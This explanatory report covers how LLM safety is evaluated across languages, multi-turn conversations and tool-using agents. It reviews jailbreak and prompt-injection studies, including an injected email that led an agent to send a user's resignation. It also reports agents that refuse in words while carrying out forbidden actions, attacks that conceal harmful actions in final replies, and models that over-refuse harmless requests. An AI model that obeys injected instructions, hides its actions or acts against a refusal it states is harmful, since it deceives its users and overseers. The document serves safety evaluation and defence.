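*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested the effects of language and setting separately. The researchers wrote 670 harmful tasks in four versions, in English or Korean and with American or Korean institutions and places. Another 565 tasks had no local detail, so only their language varied. Across 14 models, answers in Korean usually contained less harmful material. On average, switching to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points out of 100. Switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4, although the researchers had expected local detail to make attacks more effective.

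But the attacks had been developed in English, by testing and revising them against mostly American models, and translation may have spoiled the wording that made them work. The team therefore removed the jailbreak techniques and asked for the same harmful things plainly. The difference between Korean and English then depended on the kind of model:

| | Harm score with jailbreak techniques | Share of plain requests answered |
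|---|---:|---:|
| Five closed models | 4.0 points lower in Korean | 4.5 points lower in Korean |
| Five open models | 13.7 points lower in Korean | 6.0 points higher in Korean |

The translated attacks had hidden the fact that the open models were weaker in Korean. Korean seems to have made the closed models more cautious. Some of that caution was indiscriminate, since refusals of harmless requests also rose in Korean, in some cases to about double. Even when they answered harmful requests, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean.

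*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports a much larger problem. Across ten widely used models and 78 low-resource languages, between 21.9% and 44.4% of requests that a model had handled safely in English got an unsafe answer in translation, depending on the model. This measure usefully excludes requests that already got unsafe answers in English, but it counts only the failures that translation adds, not those it removes. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests in English and to a different 10 in Welsh. It is equally safe in both languages, but on this measure Welsh bypasses its safeguards on 10 of the 90 requests it handled safely in English, or 11%.

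These results are consistent with English being the weakest language for some models, but they show that safe behaviour in English is a poor guarantee of safe behaviour in less common languages. Migone also found that garbled translations complicate the comparison between language families, and that nine of the ten models changed rank under different versions of the calculation. The size of the problem is therefore better established than which model is most affected.

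### Does the new version ask for the same thing?

Some rewordings make a request harmless, so the model should answer it. If the customer asks for a story in which a cashier whispers a discount code, the assistant can harmlessly make up a code. A test that treats every cooperative reply as a failure would wrongly record this as a jailbreak. When a clumsy rewording removes the harm, the model's sensible answer shouldn't count as evidence of either good or bad safeguards.

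Translation errors can change the meaning of a test request. In MultiJail, the set of requests that Zhang and colleagues used, one translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated requests and found noticeable problems in 11%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so it wasn't the main reason that languages differed. But severe mistranslations were more common than expected among the most extreme results, which an evaluator is likely to investigate first.

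Even a perfect translation can change the meaning. Native speakers examined 30 requests with perfect translations and extreme results, and found that 12 involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch. Some referred to things specific to the United States, and some sounded less threatening in the other language. The law can differ too. In the network's tests, one request was meant to involve breaching the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem. The Cantonese reviewers judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse.

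Other requests were doubtful as attacks even before they were translated. An AI model classified 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, although the set is supposed to consist of attacks. One asks how to stop criminals from using the speaker's credit card details. Refusing that request would raise a model's safety score but make the model less useful.

Evaluators can check a rewording before they use it. For the Korean tests, native speakers replaced American institutions with comparable Korean ones, then translated the result back into English to check that the intent had not changed. When the original request was disguised, they removed the disguise, translated the text and put the disguise back.

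Testers can also pair each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes 450 items built this way, with harmless questions that sound dangerous and unsafe questions that resemble them. *FORTRESS* (2025), which Lee and colleagues built on, has 500 such pairs in its public set. A safeguard that detects the harm should block only the harmful request in each pair, while one that has just become more likely to block Korean text will tend to block both.

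A third check is to score what the answer contains, not whether the model cooperated. FORTRESS gives each harmful request its own list of four to seven questions, written by experts, about what a harmful answer would include. The Korean version weights its questions by severity. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores

r = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the answer contains harmful item i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is a weight from 1 to 3. A story that contains none of the dangerous details scores zero, and one that contains them all scores 1, whatever the fictional excuse.

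### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The simplest way to limit disputes about framing is to test only requests that no framing could justify. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, does this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index covers harms, chosen with industry partners, that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use, including offensive hacking, the sexual abuse of children, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If a model refuses a plain request in one of these areas but answers it in another form, a claimed professional purpose doesn't make the answer acceptable.

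The index combines four public evaluations with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether models still refuse when the tester uses common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything on a sensitive subject.

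Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety filters. This reasonably approximates what a determined user could access, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out. But when a closed model scores higher, the difference may come from the filters around it rather than better training.

The index also leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. Most requests to the shop's assistant depend on them too, since a staff code is ordinary information for staff but secret from customers. A good score on the index wouldn't show that the assistant can tell these two cases apart.

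Recent models don't always refuse, even when a request involves the gravest harms. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests for help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. These figures combine single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation, so they don't show how much rewording alone contributes.

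## What does a conversation of several turns reveal that one message does not?

Rewording changes a single message, but in a conversation the earlier messages also affect how the model responds, and the user can learn from each reply what to try next. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism describes grading nearly 2,500 answers from 27 leading models. Each answer was to a single question, with no follow-up and no second try after a refusal. The organisation calls this "close to the easiest examination" a model could face, since ordinary users start pressing the model within minutes of being refused.

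### What earlier messages add

A chatbot's only memory of a conversation is normally the text. Before each reply, the model processes the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so anything in it can affect whether the model refuses.

A model tends to keep working within a framing it has accepted. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that they are writing a welcome leaflet for new cashiers and asks for help with the layout. The assistant agrees, which is harmless. Several messages later, the customer asks it to fill in the section on staff discounts. By then, the request looks like the next part of a job the assistant has already started. Sent alone, the same request would raise the question of who was asking.

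The assistant's earlier replies can add to the pressure on it to comply. If it has already explained that staff codes resemble the public ones, the customer can ask it to finish the explanation. A reply that begins cooperatively rarely turns into an abrupt refusal, and a run of cooperative replies may similarly make a refusal less likely.

Sometimes no single message in a conversation expresses the harmful intent, as with "And the staff one?". An attacker can go further and divide a whole task into parts that each look innocent.

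Refusals also give the attacker information. If the assistant replies that it can discuss the code only with staff, the customer knows to claim to be staff. A single-message test ends at the refusal, so it can't show whether that claim would have worked. A scripted conversation can't adapt to the refusal either. Evaluators therefore also run live tests, in which a person or another model writes each message after reading the last reply.

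The conversation history can also help the defender. Someone who has asked for the code three times, with a different excuse each time, is more suspicious than someone who has asked once, and the model has all three requests in its context.

Two 2024 papers made conversations a standard part of jailbreak research. Russinovich and colleagues introduced Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocuous requests and escalates gradually. Li and colleagues published MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks), a set of 537 conversations in which human testers attacked models over 2 to 34 turns. The human attacks worked on more than 70% of harmful goals, while the reported success rates of automated, single-message attacks against the same defences were in the single digits.

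That comparison replaces programs with people and single messages with conversations, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Not all the human conversations were elaborate, either. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) break the 537 human conversations down by tactic, and 146 are direct requests.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

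Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single messages to each of 15 newer commercial models and made an average of about 466 attacks on each in conversations. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against nine of these models.

| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
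| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Attacks in conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5, but a buyer who looked only at single messages would think the two models about equally safe. The same buyer would rule out Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversation.

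The difference within each row may not be the effect of continuing the conversation after the same request, because Conley and Chang don't say that the two tests used the same harmful goals. There are also signs that the mix of content differed. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates among the single messages, while the categories with the highest rates in the conversations included murder, human exploitation and illegal forestry. Cisco says in its summary of the study that every model faced the same prompt banks. That makes the models comparable within each test, but it doesn't establish that the requests were the same in both tests.

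The Nova results suggest that the conversations weren't simply a harder test, because then every model should have done worse in them. The reversal might come from a difference in content, for instance if the Nova models were unusually willing to produce profanity. It might also come from a difference in technique, because much of the weakness to single messages came from a few kinds of attack that the conversations may have used less. Or the Nova models may become more careful as a conversation goes on. The study can't show which of these explanations is right.

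The first column also counts messages, while the second counts attacks within conversations, about 4.8 per conversation. The share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded could therefore be several times higher than the figure in the table. Each model took part in only about 97 conversations, so the difference between 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.97% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could easily be chance, though the largest gaps are too wide for that.

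The two Grok rows allow a cleaner comparison because the model and the attacks are the same and only one setting differs. Turning on reasoning, which has the model work through a problem before it answers, halved the attacks' success rate in conversations and cut it by less than a third for single messages. This may be because reasoning gives the model a chance to reconsider where a conversation is heading. A safety score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" means little unless the evaluator also states whether reasoning was on.

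Success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Conley and Chang grouped the conversations into five strategies, whose average success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation, the approach that Crescendo made famous, to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

Cisco sells security products for AI. In its summary, it argues that protection has to move outside the model, and links the findings to one of those products, Cisco AI Defense. It also calls vulnerability to multi-turn attacks "a structural property of the current frontier". That claim is hard to reconcile with the range from 7.89% to 88.30%, which suggests that a developer's choices make a great deal of difference. Cisco's commercial interest is a good reason for independent repetitions, preferably with the same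 goals in both tests.

### Two models that started out alike

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) avoided the problem of mismatched goals by starting each conversation with the single-message test. It used 466 questions that a patient might ask a medical chatbot, such as whether bleach is safe on a wound, and continued the conversation for three more turns after each one. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The table shows the share of conversations with an unsafe reply at each turn.

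| Model and attacker | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed script | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, script reworded after each reply | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, attacker free to choose tactics | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacker free to choose tactics | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

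On the opening question, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers at rates so similar that the difference could be chance. By the fourth turn, the same attacker was getting unsafe answers from GPT-4.1-mini nineteen times as often as from Claude. The conversation history seems to have helped Claude detect the manipulation, which it explicitly pointed out in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. Sheoran and Hao hypothesize that GPT-4.1-mini instead treats a longer conversation as a sign that the user is legitimate, but they couldn't inspect how either company trained its model.

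The first three rows help show what a live attacker contributes. Rewording a script to fit the model's replies made almost no difference by the fourth turn, whereas letting the attacker choose its own tactics added 19 percentage points. Sheoran and Hao conclude that choosing the right kind of pressure matters far more than polishing the words. But about half of the free attacker's second messages just restated the request with no particular strategy, so some of the gain may have come from persistence, or from dropping scripted tactics that didn't suit the question.

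The nineteenfold gap also includes many partly unsafe answers. GPT-4.1-mini gave 13 answers with the worst score at the first turn (about 3% of conversations) and 38 at the fourth (about 8%). This rise is substantial but much smaller than the rise in the headline rates. The judge, which was the same model as the attacker, saw only the latest message and reply, so it could have missed harm that built up over several turns.

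Claude's 4.1% depends on the attacker, which in the table was GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. When Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to attack another copy of itself, the unsafe rate at the second turn was 49.4%, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini was the attacker. Nobody knows how the rest of those conversations would have gone, because the attacking copy refused to write 8% of the second messages, 32% of the third and 54% of the fourth. The software passed these refusals to the target as if a patient had written them, and the target's replies then counted as safe. An evaluator who uses a safety-trained model as the attacker needs to check that it is still attacking, or the target will look safer than it is.

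### Can filters follow a conversation?

Developers often design and test filters on single messages. Sheta and colleagues took one such detector, GradSafe, and examined whether it still worked in dialogue. GradSafe relies on the target model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. It pairs a message with a short agreement, such as "Sure", and calculates how the parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. This direction of change is called the gradient. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector scores a message x by comparing its gradient with a reference:

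S(x) = cos(∇L(x), g)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient for the message, and g is the average gradient for a set of known harmful requests. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. The detector doesn't need any output from the model, so it can block a request before the model writes harmful text.

To apply this to a conversation, Sheta and colleagues scored groups of consecutive user messages and took the highest score. They then used AUC to measure how well these scores separated the MHJ attacks from harmless conversations. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

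With groups of three messages, the detector reached an AUC of 0.98 on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when the harmless conversations were short, tidy AI-written chats about subjects like cooking and travel. The AUC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations, which Sheta and colleagues had chosen to match the attacks in length. A cut-off that flagged 9% of the artificial chats flagged 91% of the real ones. Some real conversations did contain jailbreak text, so not every alarm was a mistake, but a shop could not use a filter that flagged so many of its customers' conversations.

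On Llama, the detector did worse with more context. Scoring each user message separately gave an AUC of 0.81, while scoring all of them together gave 0.74. Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful ones. Even the better setting caught only about half of the attacks when the detector was set to flag 10% of real conversations. On a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the detector was close to guessing and did best with the full history, so less context isn't always better.

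Crescendo attacks were even harder to detect. Against 149 successful ones, none designed to fool the detector, its AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for groups of three. In groups of three, the attacks usually looked safer to the detector than real people's ordinary conversations. The attacker's messages were neutral and rather formal, and the harmful material tended to appear in the model's replies, which this detector doesn't process.

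Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter, also did worse than guessing in the same test. But its developers built it to read replies as well as requests, and Sheta and colleagues gave it only the user's messages. The result is therefore better evidence against filtering only the user's side of a conversation than against Llama Guard itself.

A filter that reads the whole conversation can still misidentify the risk in later turns. Sheoran and Hao had GPT-4.1-mini read each conversation, decide which of five kinds of medical risk, if any, the latest message carried, and attach a warning for the model answering it. It identified the right risk 95.5% of the time at the first turn but only 48.5% by the fourth. Almost all of the late errors confused one risk with another, and it passed just 1.5% of the messages as harmless. The warnings therefore still helped, cutting unsafe answers at the fourth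 turn from 78.8% to 26.6%.

But the filter also flagged 45 of 100 harmless questions, and Sheoran and Hao tested those only as single messages. A filter that was more likely to flag any long conversation, harmless or not, would also have missed few of these attacks. To rule that out, an evaluator would need to test harmless conversations of the same length, including some in which a worried patient asks the same thing twice.

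### Does the history itself do the work?

When a model gives worse answers as a conversation goes on, the history may have weakened its safeguards, or the later messages may be harder to handle. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, shows how difficult it can be to distinguish the two. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 after the first message to 6.5 after the second and 5.5 after the third. Most of the decline in safety came with the second message, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini under the free attacker. That timing doesn't suggest a slow build-up, but it doesn't show how models would have responded to the second message alone.

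The obvious check is to send the later messages without the earlier ones. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, did this with attacks from two automated methods, each limited to five turns. They removed messages from the beginning of a successful attack, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation and let the target model write new replies. They call the smallest number of final messages that still works the effective horizon:

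H = min{k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε}

In this formula, v is the original attack's harmfulness score, ṽₖ is the score for its last k messages alone, and ε is the small drop in score that the researchers allow. If a customer obtained the code with five messages but the last two alone would have been enough, the effective horizon is 2.

On average, about half of the messages were enough. For two-message attacks, the ratio of effective horizon (the number of messages needed) to full length averaged 0.73 with one method and 0.68 with the other. This ratio can only be 0.5 or 1 for two messages, so the final message must have worked alone in about 54% of cases with the first method and 64% with the second. A single-message test could have found those jailbreaks if the evaluator had known what to send. For longer attacks, the ratio was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. It averaged 0.51 across 111 successful five-message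 attacks, which means they needed about two and a half messages on average, so some earlier messages still mattered.

The measure may understate the importance of conversation history, because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next and each shortened version of an attack is another chance for the attack to succeed by luck. The attacks were also short and automated, so the result may not hold for a person who spends thirty messages gaining a model's cooperation.

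An attacker may need earlier messages to discover a later one that would work without them. Suppose the customer's first three questions are refused, and the customer learns from the refusals that the assistant makes exceptions for managers. The fourth message, in which the customer claims to be a manager, may work in a fresh conversation, but the customer needed the first three to think of it. Discussing their results, Wei, Lee and Erichson likewise note that current methods may need the removed turns to discover the later ones.

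Attacks written in advance also separate these two roles, because nobody adjusts them to the target's replies. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 such conversations of two to six messages. They cover 2,665 distinct harmful goals, more than any of the four earlier collections used for comparison. They also had higher success rates than those collections, which include MHJ, in most of the tests, so a live attacker isn't essential.

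However, the trial and error had already taken place. Song and colleagues trained models to write the attacks, tried them on a set of target models and kept those that worked often enough. They then used the successful attacks as training material for the next round. This selection makes the collection a demanding test, but its success rates don't show how often a typical conversation would get past a model's safeguards. Song and colleagues also report that safeguards against some kinds of harm look strong in single-message tests but are much weaker in conversations. A developer who used only single-message tests to decide which safeguards to strengthen might therefore choose the wrong ones.

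When a multi-turn attack succeeds, evaluators can, with little extra work, resend its last message alone, then its last two, and so on, several times each. If the last message works alone, the model has a single-message weakness that the conversation happened to uncover. If only the full exchange works, the developer needs to look at how the model handles framings it has already accepted and its own earlier replies.

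A short effective horizon is mildly encouraging for filters, since the messages that matter will often be recent. Wei, Lee and Erichson also looked at a monitor that decides after every turn whether to block a conversation. In training, such a monitor can receive credit for how the rest of the conversation turns out or only for the current turn. This choice made almost no difference to the monitor's performance once they had adjusted its cut-off. The monitor still had the conversation as input in both cases, so the finding concerns how to train it, not how much text it needs. The Crescendo results show that a filter can fail to recognise the relevant messages even when its input includes them.

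### Where current models stand

Most of these results concern models that their developers have since replaced. Gray Swan's tracker has more recent figures, from reports dated November 2026. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the chances were slightly lower for all three models.

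These rates are far below most of Cisco's, but the difference doesn't measure how much models have improved, because the goals and attacks were different. The rates also combine single messages with conversations, so they can't show whether a model is weaker against single messages or against conversations. Gray Swan, like Cisco, sells AI testing and protection.

The meaning of a success rate depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, each user message counts as an attempt. In the tracker's summary of the weapons tests, Gray Swan doesn't specify whether an attempt is one message or a whole conversation. If Astra's 1.4% figure for chemical weapons is the chance of success per conversation, it already includes every follow-up the attacker made. If it is the chance per message, ten independent messages would have about a 13% chance of at least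 one success.

Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers vary in skill. In one set of Gray Swan's competition results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 of those people had any success, but they averaged 133 successes each.

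## What changes when the model can use tools and act?

In most of the tests so far, a successful attack produced text. If the shop's assistant can also issue refunds, read the shop's mail and send messages, a successful attack can trigger a refund or an email, and the attacker doesn't have to be the customer.

The model still only writes text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies details such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. Developers use the term "harness" for the software that runs this cycle, together with its tools and standing instructions.

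### What tools add

A tool's result can contain text that anyone might have written. The model reads it in the same stream as the developer's instructions and the user's request, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes this as a new form of an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), a US government body that tests AI systems, uses the term agent hijacking for a prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions its user never intended.

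*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI found on its own browser agent. An automated attacker placed a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. An output filter that withholds bad replies can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

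Tools also give an agent permissions, and permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the shop's owner lets the assistant read incoming email, which seems safe because reading changes nothing. The owner also lets it see next month's sale prices so that it can answer the owner's questions about them, and send email so that it can confirm deliveries. Then a rival's newsletter arrives, containing an instruction for any AI system that reads it to reply with the shop's upcoming prices. The assistant reads the instruction, looks up the prices and sends them.

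Removing any one of the three permissions would have prevented the leak. Without incoming mail, the rival can't reach the assistant. Without the price list, the assistant has nothing worth sending. Without outgoing mail, the newsletter may still mislead the assistant, but it can't send the prices out. An evaluator who tested each permission with the other two switched off would therefore find no leak. What a permission allows isn't always obvious from its name. For example, an assistant that can fill in web forms can send information out even without an email account.

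ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, combined a web browser, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that prompt injections could do more damage than in its earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. OpenAI launched the agent with several added limits, including restricted network access for the terminal.

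OpenAI's tests of the model without most of those protections fit the concern. When using the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases. It resisted 78% of attempts to extract data that was already in the conversation, but only 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. The model scored lowest on the test that combined the most abilities, although the cases may also have differed in difficulty. An earlier OpenAI browser agent based on the o3 model resisted both kinds of data theft slightly more often, scoring 80% and 75%.

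### The same model in chat and as an agent

Even without a third party, tools can change how a model responds to its own user. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser and paired each with a chat version. For instance, they paired the task of writing and sending a harmful message with a chat request to write it. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the chat requests but attempted 74% of the browser tasks.

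To test two simple explanations for the drop in refusals, the researchers put a long, irrelevant web page in front of the chat requests to imitate the amount of text an agent reads, and separately gave the chat models dummy tools. Neither change alone reproduced the drop, although the long page did make Gemini 1.5 less safe. Kumar and colleagues suspected that developers had done too little safety training in settings that combine long text and tools. The drop was also far from universal, as agents based on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10% of the tasks.

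When Kumar and colleagues added four jailbreak methods, at least one approach worked on the GPT-4o agent for each of the 100 tasks. This 100% success rate counts success on any of up to five separate attempts per task, so it doesn't measure a combined attack. Either a plain request or a human rewrite worked for 98 of the tasks.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) also measured whether an agent could finish the harmful task. This matters because an agent that stops halfway may have achieved little, whereas a chatbot that begins to comply and then refuses may already have revealed the answer. The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, expanded to 440 with variants, and each requires two to eight simulated tools. Each task is graded with a checklist that gives partial credit for completed steps, and the harm score is the average grade.

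Without a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the tasks and had a harm score of 13.5%. A jailbreak written for chatbots and slightly adapted for agents raised the score to 68.7%. On the tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken model scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. The jailbreak therefore removed many of the refusals without making the agent noticeably less competent. Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% without a jailbreak because it refused only 1.1% of the tasks.

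Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote similar requests that needed no tools. The table shows how often four models refused in each setting.

| Model | Chat | Agent | Chat with jailbreak | Agent with jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% | 100% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% | 72.7% | 29.5% |

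For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moving from chat to an agent reduced refusals by about 7 percentage points, and adding the jailbreak in chat reduced them by about 23. Doing both reduced them by 66, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. An evaluator who tested each change separately would have badly underestimated their combined effect. For GPT-4o, the two effects added up, and Claude 3 Haiku refused slightly more with both changes than with neither. The comparison used at most 76 tasks, and the jailbreak had been adapted to the agent format, which may have made it less effective in chat.

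*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises two later studies that found the same gap in other kinds of agent. Chiang and colleagues built a web agent that failed to decline 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them when used outside the agent. Saha and colleagues found that putting models inside coding agents increased attack success by a factor of 1.6 on average.

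Newer models have the problem too, though often to a lesser degree. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that came with images, first without tools and then with tools for examining the image. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

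These tools could zoom in on a picture, label it, read its text or run code on it. They couldn't send a message or spend money, so any harm was in the model's answer. Using them still made refusals less likely. The researchers ruled out some obvious causes by varying the instructions and by replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. The failure rate was 34.2% with the fake tool and 34.0% with the real one, which suggests that the process of using tools mattered more than what they returned.

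One possible explanation is that the original request loses influence as tool results accumulate. Failures were more common in runs with more tool calls, but this is weak evidence because a model that is about to refuse would probably make fewer tool calls anyway. A better test repeated the user's request and image just before the final answer. This reduced failures in all the models tested, which is consistent with the explanation.

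The size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports one comparison in which the same model refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% of the same requests in an agent format. Evaluators therefore can't add Takehi and colleagues' average of 5.7 points to a chat score as a general correction.

### Refusing in words while acting

Suppose a customer demands a refund without proof of purchase. The assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can't do that without a receipt", but its log shows that it has already issued the refund.

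Kumar and colleagues noticed browser agents that apologised, said they couldn't help and then continued with the task. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured this mismatch between words and actions in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six leading models simulated tools in areas such as medicine, finance and law, and counted a mismatch when a model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused in its final message. Even when the models had standing instructions to check that each action was authorised, the researchers found 219 such cases across the six models, or about 5% of the attack runs under those instructions if the runs were evenly divided.

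Some mismatches were more serious than others. In most of the simulated settings, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. If a model opened a file, found private records and then declined to share them, this would count as a mismatch even though the user learned nothing. Opening the file is still a failure if the model was not authorized to do so, but it is much less serious than sending the records to a stranger.

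In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took the requests a model had refused in chat and checked how often a matching request with tools led to an unsafe tool call. For five open models, the share ranged from 10% for Command R to 52% for Qwen3. Like Migone's measure for translation, this measure counts the failures the new setting adds but not those it removes. The tool versions also named particular tools, so part of the change may come from wording.

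A model can score low on this measure because it rarely uses tools, even if it doesn't choose its actions carefully. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1. If a developer made Command R use its tools more often, its safety score could get worse even if its judgement stayed the same.

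Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusal. The pattern was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weak pattern predicted unsafe calls fairly well in all five. But when they restored the pattern to its level in chat, most models still made most of the unsafe calls, so the weaker pattern is only part of the explanation. Where restoring it did help, it usually stopped the model from using a tool at all rather than leading it to a safer call.

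Evaluators also have to decide whether to count attempted actions, completed ones or both. Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal information from tool results. It reduced leaks in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often. Evaluators therefore need both counts to see how the models behave and how much the software helps. Checking calls one at a time can still miss a harmful task made up of calls that each look harmless.

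### How often can outsiders hijack an agent?

In hijacking tests, the user's task is legitimate and the harmful instructions come from a third party. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) ran such tests using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. The agent used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks.

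The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks that the team had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated environments they weren't designed for. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar gap between standard attacks and one designed for the target when they tested a layered pipeline.

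CAISI also found that repeated attempts raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The much smaller rise suggests that the agent was consistently vulnerable in some cases and consistently resistant in others. A single average can't show this, and it combines tasks with very different consequences. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to download and run a malicious program.

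Gray Swan then ran a much larger test as a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attack attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used specialised tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Participants could revise their attacks after seeing how the agents responded.

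Attacks sometimes succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But across the 37 scenarios used in the main results, at least one attack worked in 13 against Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the headline figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those cases the final reply also met the conditions set for it. If an agent sends away private files, they are gone even if its reply tells the user what happened.

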